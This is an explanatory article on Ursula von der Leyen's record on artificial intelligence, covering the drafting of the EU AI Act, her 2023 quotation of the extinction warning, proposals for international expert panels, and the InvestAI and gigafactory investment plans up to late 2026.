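# Ursula von der Leyen on artificial intelligence: extinction risk, the AI Act and Europe's AI ambitions

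## From the 2019 pledge to a draft AI law, 2019–2022

Ursula von der Leyen is a German politician who has led the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), since 1 December 2019. She trained as a physician and belongs to the Christian Democratic Union, Germany's main centre-right party. Under Chancellor Angela Merkel she was minister for family affairs from 2005, for labour from 2009 and for defence from 2013 to 2019. The European Parliament re-elected her in July 2024, and her second term began that December. She promised a law on artificial intelligence (AI) before she took office, and in 2023 she quoted a warning of human extinction. She turned towards investment and lighter rules in 2025, and in September 2026 she called for Europe to help laboratories slow the most advanced models.

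### What a Commission President can do

The Commission President has more power over what the EU proposes than over what it finally decides. As Baraník (2026) explains in *The 2026 State of the Union address*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the President sets the guidelines for the Commission's work, gives each commissioner a portfolio and can reshuffle portfolios later. The Commission also drafts most EU laws, since Parliament and the member states generally cannot initiate them, although national leaders increasingly "invite" it to propose particular measures. Each September the President sets out plans for the coming year in the State of the Union address to Parliament, and in October the Commission turns them into a work programme.

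Von der Leyen cannot pass an AI law herself, because a proposal takes effect only if Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, both agree to it. Either can rewrite it. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the draft law, describes the two as deciding "on equal footing". She also does not control national budgets. In February 2020 the Commission repeated a goal from its 2018 AI strategy of attracting more than €20 billion of AI investment a year across the EU. The EU's own research funding for AI had come to €1.5 billion over the previous three years, so most of the money would have to come from companies and national governments.

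A Commission President therefore needs little help to keep a promise to propose a law, so it is fair to hold von der Leyen to her first promise on AI.

### The hundred-day pledge

Von der Leyen made the pledge in July 2019, in the political guidelines she put to the European Parliament as a candidate. "In my first 100 days in office, I will put forward legislation," she wrote. The law would set out a coordinated European approach to AI's implications for people and the ethical questions it raises. She cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the precedent because many other countries had copied it. She also promised to prioritise AI in EU spending. Parliament approved her commissioners that November by 461 votes to 157, and ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI* reported the hundred-day promise as part of her agenda.

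Some observers worried more about the content of such a law than its timing. Before she took office, the Atlantic Council's *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation* described the challenge as writing European values into law without "overregulation that might hinder innovation and investment", a trade-off her critics and defenders have argued over ever since.

The hundredth day fell on 9 March 2020. On 19 February, day 81, the Commission published a white paper, a document that sets out policy options and invites comment. The draft law followed on 21 April 2021, day 508. Read literally, the pledge was missed by more than thirteen months. The pandemic may well have slowed the later work, but it does not explain the missed deadline, since the World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until 11 March 2020, two days after the deadline.

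The Commission never quite acknowledged this. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recalled that the President had announced "a coordinated European approach", but omitted the word "legislation" and any mention of the hundred days. Two weeks later, *A Union that strives for more* (2020), the Commission's account of its first hundred days, said it had "focused on delivering its most important priorities".

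The promise itself seems to have been the mistake, because the EU treaties oblige the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law. The white paper's call for comments ran to 19 May 2020, ninety days after publication, so the consultation alone would have taken nearly all the time von der Leyen had allowed. The Commission had also not decided whether Europe needed an AI law. It wrote that new legislation "may be needed", and that any change should address "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". An expert group was still revising its ethics guidelines after more than 350 organisations had tried them out. To propose a bill in March 2020, the Commission would have had to skip most of this work.

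### What the white paper asked

The Commission in effect asked respondents which uses of AI needed special rules and what those rules should be. It suggested treating a use as high-risk if it took place in a sector where serious harm is likely, such as healthcare or transport, and if the particular use was itself likely to cause such harm. A hospital's appointment software would not count as high-risk, because a fault in it would rarely hurt anyone badly. AI used for recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in any sector, as would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

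The Commission suggested duties for high-risk systems on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, with checks before sale. It also suggested a voluntary quality label for all other systems. It deferred a decision on facial recognition in public places and announced "a broad European debate" on whether anything could justify it. The law firm CMS noted in *High-risk AI* that an earlier, leaked draft dealt with surveillance technology in a way that the published version did not.

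Von der Leyen presented the paper herself. In her *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (2020), she compared high-risk AI to cars, cosmetics and toys, which must be tested and certified before they reach the European market. She named recruitment, healthcare, transport and policing as sensitive areas and said that "a person must always be in control of critical decisions". But most of the speech was about opportunity. She said that Europe had a "pole position" in AI, citing its share of industrial robots and scientific articles. The white paper, however, put AI investment in 2016 at about €3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1 billion in North America.

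In September, von der Leyen (2020) gave a new date for the law, telling Parliament in *State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* that the Commission would propose it "next year". She said AI would "open up new worlds for us" but that "this world also needs rules". "Algorithms must not be a black box," she said, and she called for clear rules for when something went wrong. Her remarks on AI were a short passage in a longer plea to make the 2020s "Europe's Digital Decade". She complained that companies never used 80% of the industrial data they collected, promised a European cloud and announced €8 billion for supercomputers. Her aim was "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on technology from elsewhere. The Commission later set targets. According to *Mapping the European Union's Digital Agenda for 2021*, by the IIEA, a Dublin think tank, one was for three in four EU companies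 to be using cloud services, big data and AI by 2030.

### How the draft AI Act worked

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the law von der Leyen had promised. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* soon became known as the AI Act. Its central idea is that legal duties should depend on how AI is used, because the same technique can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

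The Commission placed a short list of banned practices at the top. The draft would have barred systems likely to harm people by manipulating them below the level of awareness or by exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people. It would also have barred "social scoring" by public authorities, in which a state rates people on their general conduct and treats those with low scores worse. Police would have been barred from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing children, prevent imminent attacks or trace suspects in serious crimes.

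High-risk uses ranked below the banned ones, and companies could sell systems for them only after meeting certain duties. Some involved safety parts of products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. The rest fell in eight listed areas, including education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. This list replaced the white paper's two-part test. A list is easier for a company to apply but needs updating as new uses appear.

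The Commission proposed lighter duties where the danger was deception. A company offering a chatbot would have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake, a realistic fabricated image or recording, would have to label it. For all other uses, the Commission proposed only voluntary codes of conduct.

Take software that ranks job applicants. It does not manipulate anyone and is not a state's social score, so the bans do not touch it. The next step is the high-risk list, which covers AI meant for "recruitment or selection of natural persons", with "screening or filtering applications" among the examples. The ranking tool is therefore high-risk, and its maker has work to do before selling it:

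- assess and reduce the risks, and keep doing so while the product is in use;
- check that the training data are relevant and representative, since a tool trained on a firm's past hires may learn to prefer men if the firm mostly hired men;
- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs so that someone can later trace a ranking;
- give employers clear instructions, and design the tool so that a person can understand and overrule its output;
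- test it for accuracy and security.

The maker then certifies that the tool complies, puts the European conformity mark on it and enters it in a public database. The draft let makers of recruitment software certify it themselves, with no outside inspector, so von der Leyen's comparison with tested and certified products holds only loosely here. The employer must follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performs. If the product also interviews candidates by chatbot, it must make clear that they are talking to a machine. A simple calendar tool that books the interviews would carry no new duties, though data-protection and equality law would still apply to it. A rejected applicant would have been assessed by better-documented software, but the draft gave them no new right to an explanation or to complain.

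### Objections to the draft

That gap drew early criticism. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), a post on the labour-law blog Global Workplace Law and Policy, welcomed the high-risk label for AI at work and the decision to cover self-employed and platform workers, whom a leaked draft had not expressly mentioned. It still judged the proposal "far from being sufficient" to protect workers. In June 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that recognises people's faces and other features in public places, without the proposal's exceptions for police. That November more than a hundred civil society organisations asked for wider bans, duties on the bodies that use high-risk systems as well as on their makers, and a right of redress for the people affected.

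Industry-minded critics, by contrast, objected to the act's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated in July 2021 that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had estimated the draft's costs for the Commission replied that this figure applied the burden to AI spending in general, when the heavy duties fell only on high-risk systems. Their objection seems arithmetically right, but the cost depended on how many products would be classed as high-risk, which was harder to know in advance.

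The Commission had given its general answer on the day of publication, in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). In it, Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, said that the rules would "intervene where strictly needed", when safety and fundamental rights were at stake, and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, stressed AI's industrial potential. This answered companies better than it answered rights groups, who complained that the Commission had defined "strictly needed" too narrowly. The Commission did not change its text, and the dispute passed to Parliament and the Council.

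### The harms she named, and one she did not

After the Commission published the draft, AI shrank to one line in von der Leyen's biggest speech of the year. In *State of the Union 2021*, von der Leyen (2021) listed among the Commission's recent proposals one "to channel the power of artificial intelligence". Her digital passage was about semiconductors, then in short supply. "There is no digital without chips," she said, and announced a European Chips Act to rebuild production in Europe. She called this a matter of "tech sovereignty" as well as competitiveness. Baraník's summary of her September 2022 address, which centred on Ukraine and energy, does not mention AI.

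In these years, the harms that von der Leyen and the Commission described came from flawed or intrusive decisions about individual people. In February 2020 she warned that a diagnostic tool trained mainly on men's data would not be fit for treating women, and that September she spoke of unconscious bias "in people, institutions and even in algorithms". The European Commission's white paper listed opaque decision-making, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal misuse, and raised the possibility of mass surveillance by states and of employers watching their staff. It cited research in which facial-analysis programs made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. It considered deaths only of the kind a self-driving car might cause by misreading an object on the road.

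Neither these speeches nor the white paper mention catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass death or a loss of human control over the technology. In her 2021 address, von der Leyen told Parliament that "you no longer need armies and missiles to cause mass damage", but she was talking about cyberattacks on hospitals and power over elections through a smartphone, and did not connect either with AI. The white paper left out military uses. It also described AI systems as "largely defined and constrained" by their developers, with humans setting the goals. On that assumption, losing control of a system is hardly a separate danger, and the remedies are the ones the Commission chose, namely better data, documentation and a person able to overrule the machine.

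The omission is weak evidence of either foresight or blindness. Researchers had been warning about loss of control for years, but in 2020 few governments treated it as a matter for legislation, and biased and intrusive systems already existed. Still, the omission shaped the law. A scheme that sorts AI by intended use has an obvious category for a recruitment tool, but none for a model that can write code, draft letters and answer medical questions. Lawmakers added rules for such general-purpose models only during the later negotiations.

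## The extinction warning and the call for a global AI panel, 2023 to early 2024

The draft AI Act had no category for a system like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and millions of people were soon using. Some researchers and company heads were by then warning of far larger dangers than biased recruitment tools. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Von der Leyen read the statement aloud to the European Parliament that September.

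### The September 2023 speech

Von der Leyen (2023) devoted a passage to AI in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, on 13 September. She first said that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help to address climate change. She then said that "we also should not underestimate the very real threats". She quoted the warning, which she attributed to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

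Her own claims, in the sentences around the quotation, were that the threats were real, that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", and that this left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". She did not say how likely she thought extinction was, or how it might come about. But she introduced the quotation as an example of a real threat and expressed no doubt about it, so she seems to have found the warning credible enough to justify action, without adopting it as a forecast. Three days earlier, she had used milder words in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023), where she spoke of "systemic societal risks" and noted that AI's own makers were asking politicians to regulate it.

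In response, she proposed a global framework with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The main guardrail was the AI Act, which was still a draft. She called it "already a blueprint for the whole world" and urged Parliament and the Council to adopt it quickly. She also recalled that she had committed to "a legislative approach" in her first hundred days. This softened her 2019 pledge, which was for legislation itself and which she had missed.

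On governance, she asked for a single system of supervision in Europe and an international panel of AI experts. On innovation, she offered European start-ups time on the EU's public supercomputers, because training a large model takes more computing power than most young companies can afford. Commissioner Thierry Breton said this access would cut training times "from months or years to days or weeks", as Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The Commission proposed the necessary change to EU law in January 2024.

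She supported the offer by saying that Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, which was false. The June 2023 TOP500 list, the standard ranking, had two EU machines in its top five, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The offer was also less new than it sounded, since she said seven weeks later that start-ups already had access to both machines.

Seven American firms had agreed to voluntary safety rules with the White House that July, and von der Leyen wanted firms in Europe to follow the AI Act's principles before the law required them to. She said all of this should lead to "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI".

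### A climate panel for AI

Von der Leyen's model for the expert body was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which picks unpaid authors from experts nominated by governments and observer organisations. Other experts and then governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. A full round takes five to seven years, but member governments cannot easily disown the findings afterwards.

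She kept the IPCC's purpose of giving policymakers the latest science but changed the membership. Her panel would have "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". Company employees can serve as IPCC authors and trade associations can attend as observers, but companies have no seats. There is a reasonable case for giving AI companies some role, because only they can study their unreleased models and they hold much of the evidence about the released ones, though they would be helping to judge their own products. She also wanted the panel to support a "fast and globally coordinated response", which would be hard if governments had to approve its text line by line. She did not say whether they would, or who would appoint the members, though in New Delhi she had said the effort must eventually reach the wider United Nations.

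Canada and France had already announced an international panel on AI in 2018, also inspired by the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for cooperation with much less influence than the IPCC. This makes it hard to credit von der Leyen with the bodies that followed her speech.

On 26 October 2023, six weeks after von der Leyen's address, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak proposed the first of them, a global expert panel that would "take inspiration" from the IPCC, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). A week later, at the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, the countries present and the EU agreed to support it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) again credited the IPCC and did not mention von der Leyen. She may have influenced him, but the comparison was common enough that he could have made it without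 her.

The result was the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, and governments nominate an advisory panel. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the work to summarising existing research on the most capable models, without policy recommendations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, published as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The experts had full discretion over its content, so governments cannot weaken it, but governments also have not committed themselves to its findings as they do at the IPCC.

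The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to what von der Leyen described, because it covers benefits as well as risks and belongs to the whole UN. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Members from the private sector serve as individuals, not company representatives.

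The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio, one of its two chairs, said in the United Nations (2026) announcement that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first full report should inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. The EU welcomed the panel's appointments. But Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body, so von der Leyen looks more like an early supporter of the panel than its founder.

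Her influence is easier to see in the AI Act's own scientific panel, because the Commission helped negotiate its creation and chooses its members. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise EU and national officials on general-purpose models and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, can send the Commission formal alerts about systemic risks. The panel's role is to advise regulators rather than publish a global assessment, and it held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026. Von der Leyen had proposed a single body that included both experts and companies, but the act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and lets companies sit in a separate advisory forum.

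### The Hiroshima code and Bletchley Park

While the panel was still an idea, von der Leyen endorsed commitments that companies could make immediately. The G7 group of rich democracies, in which the EU takes part, had started talks on advanced AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The Commission helped draft the resulting principles, and Vice-President Věra Jourová went to Japan in October to open a consultation on them, as EU Reporter described in *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). On 30 October the G7 leaders agreed eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Developers who follow the code look for risks and misuse, share information about them, report incidents, invest in security and help users recognise AI-generated content.

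In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), von der Leyen called on developers to sign the code "as soon as possible". Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, noted that the governments had not yet released a list of signatories. No one could penalise a company that ignored the code, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, later began to publish companies' own accounts of how they apply it.

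Three days later, at Bletchley Park, she asked for more than promises. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) said that her thinking had moved on since she proposed a climate-style panel, and she now set out four measures:

1. public funding and supercomputer time for independent scientists, so that they can evaluate AI systems themselves;
2. internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety;
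3. routine reporting and follow-up of every significant incident, whether error or misuse caused it;
4. an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers", meaning people or organisations whose warnings the authorities take seriously.

The third measure was modelled on aviation, where investigators publish what they find after an accident and airlines and manufacturers act on it. Her reason was technical: "Complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested." Some faults will therefore appear only in use, and developers must be ready to act on them quickly. This account of AI risk is more specific than anything in her September speech, and it does not depend on whether extinction is likely. She also no longer included technology companies on the panel, and now stressed scientists who were independent and "free to call out those risks".

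Von der Leyen said responsibility should grow with a model's capability, and that public authorities needed binding rules and powers to intervene as a "backstop to self regulation". She supported a new European AI Office to supervise the most advanced models. She did not suggest a pause, a licence for training or any limit on model capability.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Her call for binding rules came during delicate negotiations over the AI Act. Parliament wanted to impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Later in November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament and the Council agreed on binding duties in December 2023, after about three days of talks, and the act became law in 2024.

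Under the act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the act means the risk that a highly capable model does serious, large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

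A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold, but doubling the parameters would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put it above. The provider must then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group.

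The number is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold misses some models it was meant to catch. The Commission can remedy this by designating smaller models, provided it has enough experts to find them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to frontier models, and its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

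These rules are the closest EU law comes to the extinction statement. In the act's explanatory text, lawmakers named chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. But Parliament had begun work on such models before von der Leyen's speech, so she supported the change more than she caused it.

### Was the AI Act a world first?

In New Delhi, von der Leyen said that the EU had presented "the first ever law on Artificial Intelligence" in 2020, though the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In Strasbourg, she called it "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law".

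China already had binding rules on AI. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, four weeks before the Strasbourg speech. They require providers of public chatbots to use lawful training data, label certain content and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state.

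"First ever law" is therefore misleading, because China regulated AI first, including the chatbots that had only recently become a concern in Brussels. Her claim holds with the word "comprehensive", because the Chinese regulations each cover one kind of service, while the AI Act covers uses from medical devices to policing as well as general-purpose models. Even so, the act was still only a proposal in September 2023. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the act as the "first-ever legal framework on AI", without the word "comprehensive".

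### Whom the warning served

Daniela Tafani called the extinction passage a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Her post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, went to the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian internet research centre. She did not argue the point, but other critics had argued that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the companies' products are and invites licensing rules that only large firms can afford. These critics could point to the company heads who had signed the warning, and to Time magazine's report in June 2023 that OpenAI was lobbying to soften the AI Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation.

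Rights groups had a different complaint, about which risks were getting attention. Sunak repeated the extinction warning in October, as LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). Just before his summit, more than a hundred organisations and campaigners, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to him to protest that the event focused on remote existential risks while AI was already affecting people's jobs and how the police treated them. Their letter was about the British summit, but the objection applies equally to von der Leyen's choice of quotation.

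Supporters of the warning pointed out that many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. In May, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had already answered the complaint that the warning drew attention away from other risks, saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

The final act offers some evidence on both charges. Its strictest rules for models apply only above the computing threshold, where few small firms operate, whereas a Commission captured by the large companies would be expected to give them mild duties and their rivals heavy ones. The strongest late push for softer rules came from European governments with national start-ups to protect. A weaker form of the charge is more convincing, because in September von der Leyen wanted companies on the panel that would assess their products. As for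 attention, lawmakers kept the duties for high-risk systems, added a ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and gave people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, which the rejected job applicant had lacked under the draft. Rights groups still objected to the exceptions for police facial recognition, but these dated from 2021, before anyone in the Commission was talking about extinction.

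### Trust and competition at Davos

By January 2024 von der Leyen had put the extinction warning aside. In *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*, von der Leyen (2024) told business leaders in Davos that disinformation was their main worry for the next two years, according to the forum's annual risk survey. About half the world's population lived in countries with elections that year. She said the EU's answer was the Digital Services Act, which sets out online platforms' responsibility for the content they promote, and that this mattered even more in the "new era of generative AI".

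The same survey listed AI among the top risks of the coming decade, but von der Leyen turned quickly to its benefits. "I am a tech-optimist," she said, and as a physician she pointed to healthcare. She presented the AI Act as a way to build trust, with strict rules for a few high-risk uses, such as live biometric identification, and freedom for companies to innovate everywhere else. Her description matched the reasoning behind the 2021 draft but left out the rules for general-purpose models that negotiators had agreed five weeks earlier.

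Most of the passage was about competition. She said Europe had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, a greater concentration than the United States or China, and industrial data of "unrivalled quality". She repeated the supercomputer offer, comparing it with the computing power Microsoft provided for ChatGPT, and promised start-ups large amounts of data in all EU languages. She said that "first movers will be rewarded" and that Europe "must up its game".

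## Computing investment and lighter rules, 2024–2026

Von der Leyen made catching up in AI part of her bid for a second term. In the political guidelines she gave Parliament in July 2024, she wrote that the AI Act already put Europe ahead on safe AI and that Europe should now focus on innovation. She promised start-ups new supercomputing capacity within her first hundred days through "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with staff to help AI developers. She also promised a law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. This hundred-day pledge went better than the one in 2019. The Commission chose the first seven AI factories in December 2024, the month her new term began, although opening them would take much longer.

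Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness that September, a year after von der Leyen asked him for it. He estimated that Europe needed at least €750 billion of extra investment a year and argued that overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act and the GDPR, held back young companies. Warso and Keseru (2026) treat his report as the catalyst for the EU's turn from regulation to industrial policy in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the think tank Open Future. But von der Leyen had published her guidelines two months before the report, so Draghi probably strengthened a shift she had already begun. In September 2025 he went further and called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

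### Breton's exit and Virkkunen's portfolio

Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister and technology executive, had overseen the AI Act as internal market commissioner. In late 2023 he defended binding duties for general-purpose models while the French government opposed them. He was also the Commission's most combative critic of American platforms.

Breton's relations with von der Leyen broke down in public. In March 2024 he questioned on social media whether her own party really supported her. That August he sent Elon Musk, the owner of X, a letter warning him about the platform's legal duties just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with von der Leyen. He resigned on 16 September 2024. In his resignation letter he said that she had asked France to withdraw his name for personal reasons, in return for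 a more influential post for France, and he accused her of "questionable governance". The quarrel seems to have been about loyalty and authority, since he did not mention any disagreement over AI.

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative from von der Leyen's European party, took over most of Breton's digital work that December as executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. She was responsible for enforcing the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and for expanding Europe's capacity in chips, cloud services and supercomputers. Breton had also combined regulation with industrial policy, but von der Leyen added security and democracy to the title, presenting dependence on foreign technology as a political danger as well as an economic one.

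### What the €200 billion consisted of

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. The sums the Commission describes as mobilised include the private investment that public money is supposed to attract.

The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors brought together by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, pledged €150 billion, three-quarters of the total. Von der Leyen said the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion. Little of the €50 billion was new money either. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the first contributions would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

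The private pledge is harder to assess. Warso and Keseru found little detail on how the Champions Initiative would allocate or pay out its money. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the money would have gone to European AI companies anyway, and cites an OECD estimate that total AI investment in the EU was already roughly €257 billion in 2023. That estimate is broad, but it makes €200 billion over several years look less exceptional. The investors made their pledge conditional on simpler EU rules for AI.

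Von der Leyen set aside €20 billion of the total for AI gigafactories. The Commission planned four, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as an AI factory has. She called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", comparing it to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund.

American companies were spending far more. Each large American cloud company would spend around $180 billion in 2026, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, and by October Amazon was planning to spend about $220 billion, according to Fortune. At that rate, Amazon's spending would match the gigafactory fund in under six weeks and all of InvestAI in little more than a year, though some of it goes on warehouses.

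### From four gigafactories to seven

The plan changed before anyone could bid for it. The Commission first spoke of four sites, then of five, and the July 2026 call for bids was for up to seven. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs the competition. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two sizes and the work into two phases:

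| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips per site, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips per site, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The chip numbers are measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so a site with newer chips would need fewer. JUPITER, a supercomputer already running in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. A medium gigafactory could open with about as much computing power as JUPITER, and a large one with less than twice as much.

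Only the first-phase money is firm, with €1 billion from the EU that the participating countries must at least match. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not agreed on. The public side promises to buy computing time once a site is running, so that the builders can show their lenders a guaranteed customer. It does not pay for construction. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. EuroHPC JU expects a full site to cost at least €4–5 billion. At €5 billion, even if all the money went on computing equipment, the EU could pay no more than €850 million, less than the advertised maximum of €1 billion for a large site.

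The planned AI gigafactories differ considerably from CERN. In *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay from the University of Amsterdam, Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) describe the EU as a "minority tenant" in sites where private partners get most of the computing time. They also worry that chips bought now may be outdated before the sites open, in 2028 at the earliest.

The bidding rules require that a company or public body under European control lead each site and that data from the site's core operations stay in the EU. But large foreign cloud companies may be anchor customers, and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the services they sell from a site may escape its sovereignty conditions. European demand may be too small at first to pay for sites this large, so bidders who rely on a few big customers must explain how they will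 find more European ones.

Interest in the AI gigafactories fell while companies waited. About 70 came forward at first, but by June 2026 only about ten groups expected to bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, called the plan's country-by-country design "completely stupid" and said Europe needed something much larger.

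EuroHPC JU opened the call on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone proves little, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. EuroHPC JU later extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because governments needed more time to commit their share of the money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites remained 3 December and has passed.

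The plan is delayed but has not been abandoned. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) blamed the delay on the governments' dispute over the next EU budget. Three days later, five companies including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nearly two years after the Paris speech, EuroHPC JU has not chosen any winners. It had planned to pick them in early 2027 and have sites running within 18 months.

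### "A European AI"

Von der Leyen had described the project more confidently in September 2025. In *State of the Union 2025 Address*, von der Leyen (2025) told Parliament that a "European AI is essential for our future independence" and that "we are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories". The EU did not adopt the legal framework for funding them until January 2026. She also promised a multi-billion-euro fund for growing technology companies, because start-ups that could not raise enough capital in Europe were turning to foreign investors. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to capitalise on development of artificial intelligence* noted that she proposed no new AI initiatives.

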